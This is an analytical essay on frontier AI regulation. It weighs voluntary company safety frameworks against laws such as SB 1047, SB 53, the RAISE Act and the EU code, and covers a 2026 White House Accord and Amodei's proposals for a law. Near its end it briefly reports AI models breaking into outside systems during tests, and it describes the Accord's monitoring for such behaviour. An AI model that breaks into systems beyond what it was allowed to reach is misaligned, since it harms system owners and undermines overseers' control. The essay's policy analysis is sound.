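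The first serious test came in California in February 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. The state could also have sued developers who failed to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

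Wiener cited the voluntary commitments in favour of the bill. When OpenAI opposed it in August, he answered that the bill would only make large companies do what they had already committed to doing. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got many of them, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The best-known objections to California's SB 1047 rested mainly on grounds other than the companies' voluntary commitments. OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules and warned that the bill could drive talent out of California. Several of the state's members of Congress thought the science of testing models was too immature to write into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, but he rejected the idea of waiting for a catastrophe before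 acting. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, responded that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

The evidence that voluntary commitments killed SB 1047 is therefore weak. OpenAI promised to test its models and then opposed a bill that would have required it to, as the preemption model would predict. But the bill would also have exposed companies to lawsuits, and a company could sincerely support testing and still object to that.

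More direct evidence came in August 2025, when California was considering a narrower bill. OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that the state treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was asking for voluntary agreements to count in place of state duties. Its argument was reasonable, since complying with overlapping rules takes time and money. The European code is also connected to a binding law, so OpenAI was not asking to be exempt from all regulation.

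### What passed into law

Newsom signed the narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code and must meet the Act's requirements another way.

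| Duty | Voluntary version | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Promised at Seoul | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Much the same | Signatories must write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Define dangerous levels of ability or risk | Promised at Seoul | The company describes its own | Much the same | The company sets levels and must justify them |
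| Stop if the risk is too high | Promised at Seoul | Only if the company's framework requires it | In the bill that legislators passed, but removed in the deal with Hochul | Required |
| Use outside testers | Promised to the White House | The company must disclose how far it used them | Much the same | Usually required |
| Report serious incidents | General promises to share information | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

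Voluntary frameworks helped prepare the way for these laws. They supplied the basic idea that a company should define dangerous abilities in advance and state what it will do about them. They also made the laws harder to attack as impractical, because the main companies were already doing much of what the laws would require. And they gave at least one company, Anthropic, a reason to support legislation. It endorsed SB 53, arguing that without it, competition would tempt companies to cut back their own safety programmes.

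The laws added several things that no voluntary text had. A company covered by SB 53 can no longer publish its safety report weeks after releasing a new model. It must not make false statements about catastrophic risks, and the law protects employees who report such risks. The duties also cover large developers that made no voluntary commitments.

However, SB 53 leaves the content of the framework to the company, so a company that writes a vague framework faces less legal risk than one that writes a precise one. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

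The penalties also differ widely. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that makes $50 billion a year. The AI Act allows the EU to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

The frameworks may have made the laws weaker as well as easier to pass. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's mandatory audits and broad duty of care, and it mostly requires what the leading companies had already accepted. Legislators might have required more of companies if they hadn't had a ready-made model to copy. But Newsom's veto of SB 1047 explains the change at least as well, since Wiener had to write a bill the governor would sign.

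### Revising the promises

Companies have often changed their frameworks, sometimes making them less strict. In May 2025, about a week before applying its security standard to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Such people are hard to stop, and the company may have realised that it could not honestly claim to meet the old standard. Even so, a standard does little to constrain a company that can loosen it just before it applies.

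Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use. In 2023 the company had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep them safe. It now promised only to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also said it would publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

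Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be no safer. Test results had proved ambiguous, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. One company could not manage the strictest security measures without help from governments, and the US government had shown little interest in regulation. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw a need for such a change but found it worrying. He warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

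Anthropic's first reason, the standard problem of unilateral restraint, is valid, but it was just as valid in 2023, when the company made its promise anyway. By 2026, unlike in 2023, keeping the promise might soon require a real sacrifice. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months and did not prevent the revision, because it allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

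Other companies had already planned for this problem. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also make the case for regulation to the American government.

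When an AI company's safety framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor does, the company is being honest about what it would probably do anyway. The arrangement also resembles SALT II, under which each superpower kept to the limits as long as the other did. But the superpowers could count each other's missiles, while an AI company usually cannot see which safeguards a competitor uses internally. It might relax its own safeguards in the mistaken belief that a competitor has done so, and the competitor could then cite that decision as a reason to do the same. A law that applied to all AI companies would largely remove this excuse.

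### The White House Accord

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. The chief executives of several rivals supported the idea, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

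*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the Accord calls for. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, including whether the models break into other systems. An internal team should confirm that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense.

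The signatories immediately disagreed about what the Accord meant. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei thus hoped the Accord would lead to regulation, while Trump thought it made regulation unnecessary.

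Trump's remarks come close to saying that the Accord substitutes for binding rules. But he had resisted new safety rules before the Accord existed, so it probably did not replace a law he would otherwise have supported. His handling of an executive order earlier in the year suggests this. A May draft would have let the government examine powerful models for 90 days before release. Trump delayed signing it after the industry and Sacks objected, according to an adviser quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The version he signed in June allowed 30 days.

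In December the companies agreed that, by the end of the month, each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should aim to have met by then. As Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

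The Accord is easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, because anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor. The auditor's findings will be harder to check, since the reports go to the company's own board. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, makes a related objection to the outside evaluators Anthropic has invited in. His *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

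There is little sign so far that the Accord has satisfied the public. A poll for the newsletter Transformer, mentioned in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. The experiments by Malhotra and his colleagues suggest that the Accord would reduce support for regulation somewhat, since most of the leading American companies signed it. But people were also reading about AI models that had broken into outside systems during tests, which may have outweighed any reassurance from the Accord.

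### Asking to be bound

On 30 November, Amodei went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would mandate risk assessments, testing and audits. It would also place evaluators inside the companies, include measures to control the pace of development as a whole, and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. Under that limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or release. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

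OpenAI's leaders published their own appeal the same day. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and for companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, so the appeal was a considerable change, at least in its stated position.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large companies with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use. Fixed costs do weigh more on smaller companies. If compliance took $50 million a year, it would consume 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales and 50% at one with $100 million.

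How far the objection applies depends on who the law would cover. Most of SB 53's duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's outline concerns frontier models. A start-up that adapts an existing model for a law firm would not obviously be affected. Smaller models that anyone can download and modify are a harder case. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these too. A law would have to cover them to address that danger, but doing so would impose the costs that Sacks describes.

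Capture can also work through timing. Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone waits six weeks, it loses half its lead, but if a law makes both companies wait, the leader keeps all of it. The leader would therefore prefer a law to waiting alone, whether it cared only about safety or only about staying in front.

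The details of the waiting period are hard to reconcile with a plan to hold rivals back. Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period for its own models, which applies only to a model that "advances the frontier". If a law used the same test, the leader would have to wait and lose ground, while companies that were catching up would not have to wait. A law that applied to every large model would favour the leader more.

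A company that calls for a law takes a risk only if the law might pass. In September that seemed unlikely, so a company could earn goodwill by asking for strict rules it did not expect to face, much as China could by supporting a protocol in Geneva. By the end of November the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, so the same request was riskier, although Trump could still veto a bill. Amodei's second essay is therefore somewhat better evidence of sincerity than his first.

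Anthropic has also acted without waiting for a law. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay happened as described, it is the strongest evidence of Anthropic's restraint, because a company interested only in winning would have little reason to accept it. However, outsiders must rely mostly on the company's word, and a firm may postpone training for ordinary technical reasons and describe it as caution.

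The waiting period is less impressive, because Anthropic will wait only 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving its successors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, and attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen it. The difference is consistent with his argument that only a law can make companies wait long enough, but it also shows how little Anthropic will give up voluntarily. In November, the company went ahead with the stock market listing that Karpf had cited in September as a sign that its concern had limits.

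Amodei has another explanation of how voluntary steps can matter, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that are easy to copy. It is unlikely to work for a long delay, since a rival that does not delay gains time.

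Amodei's position on state laws is also some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. He wants a federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted mild and predictable rules would more likely ask Congress to override state laws. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to California was closer to that approach, although a company may also have honest reasons to dislike conflicting state laws.

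On balance, the evidence suggests that Anthropic sincerely wants regulation and also expects to do well under it. Legislators do not have to decide between these motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. A legislator who agreed could accept the companies' warning, exempt small developers and reject provisions that seemed to serve only the largest developers.

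Companies can now take positions on specific proposals in Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, hold developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the closest of the three to what Amodei has asked for, and in some respects goes further.

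A company that endorsed the SAFE AI Act with its liability rules intact would be accepting something it might later regret, so rivals would learn more from an endorsement than from another essay. They would also learn a good deal if a company praised regulation in general but lobbied against each bill. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals when the new Congress meets in January. Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, American companies would be working mainly under their own frameworks and the state laws until the second half of 2028.
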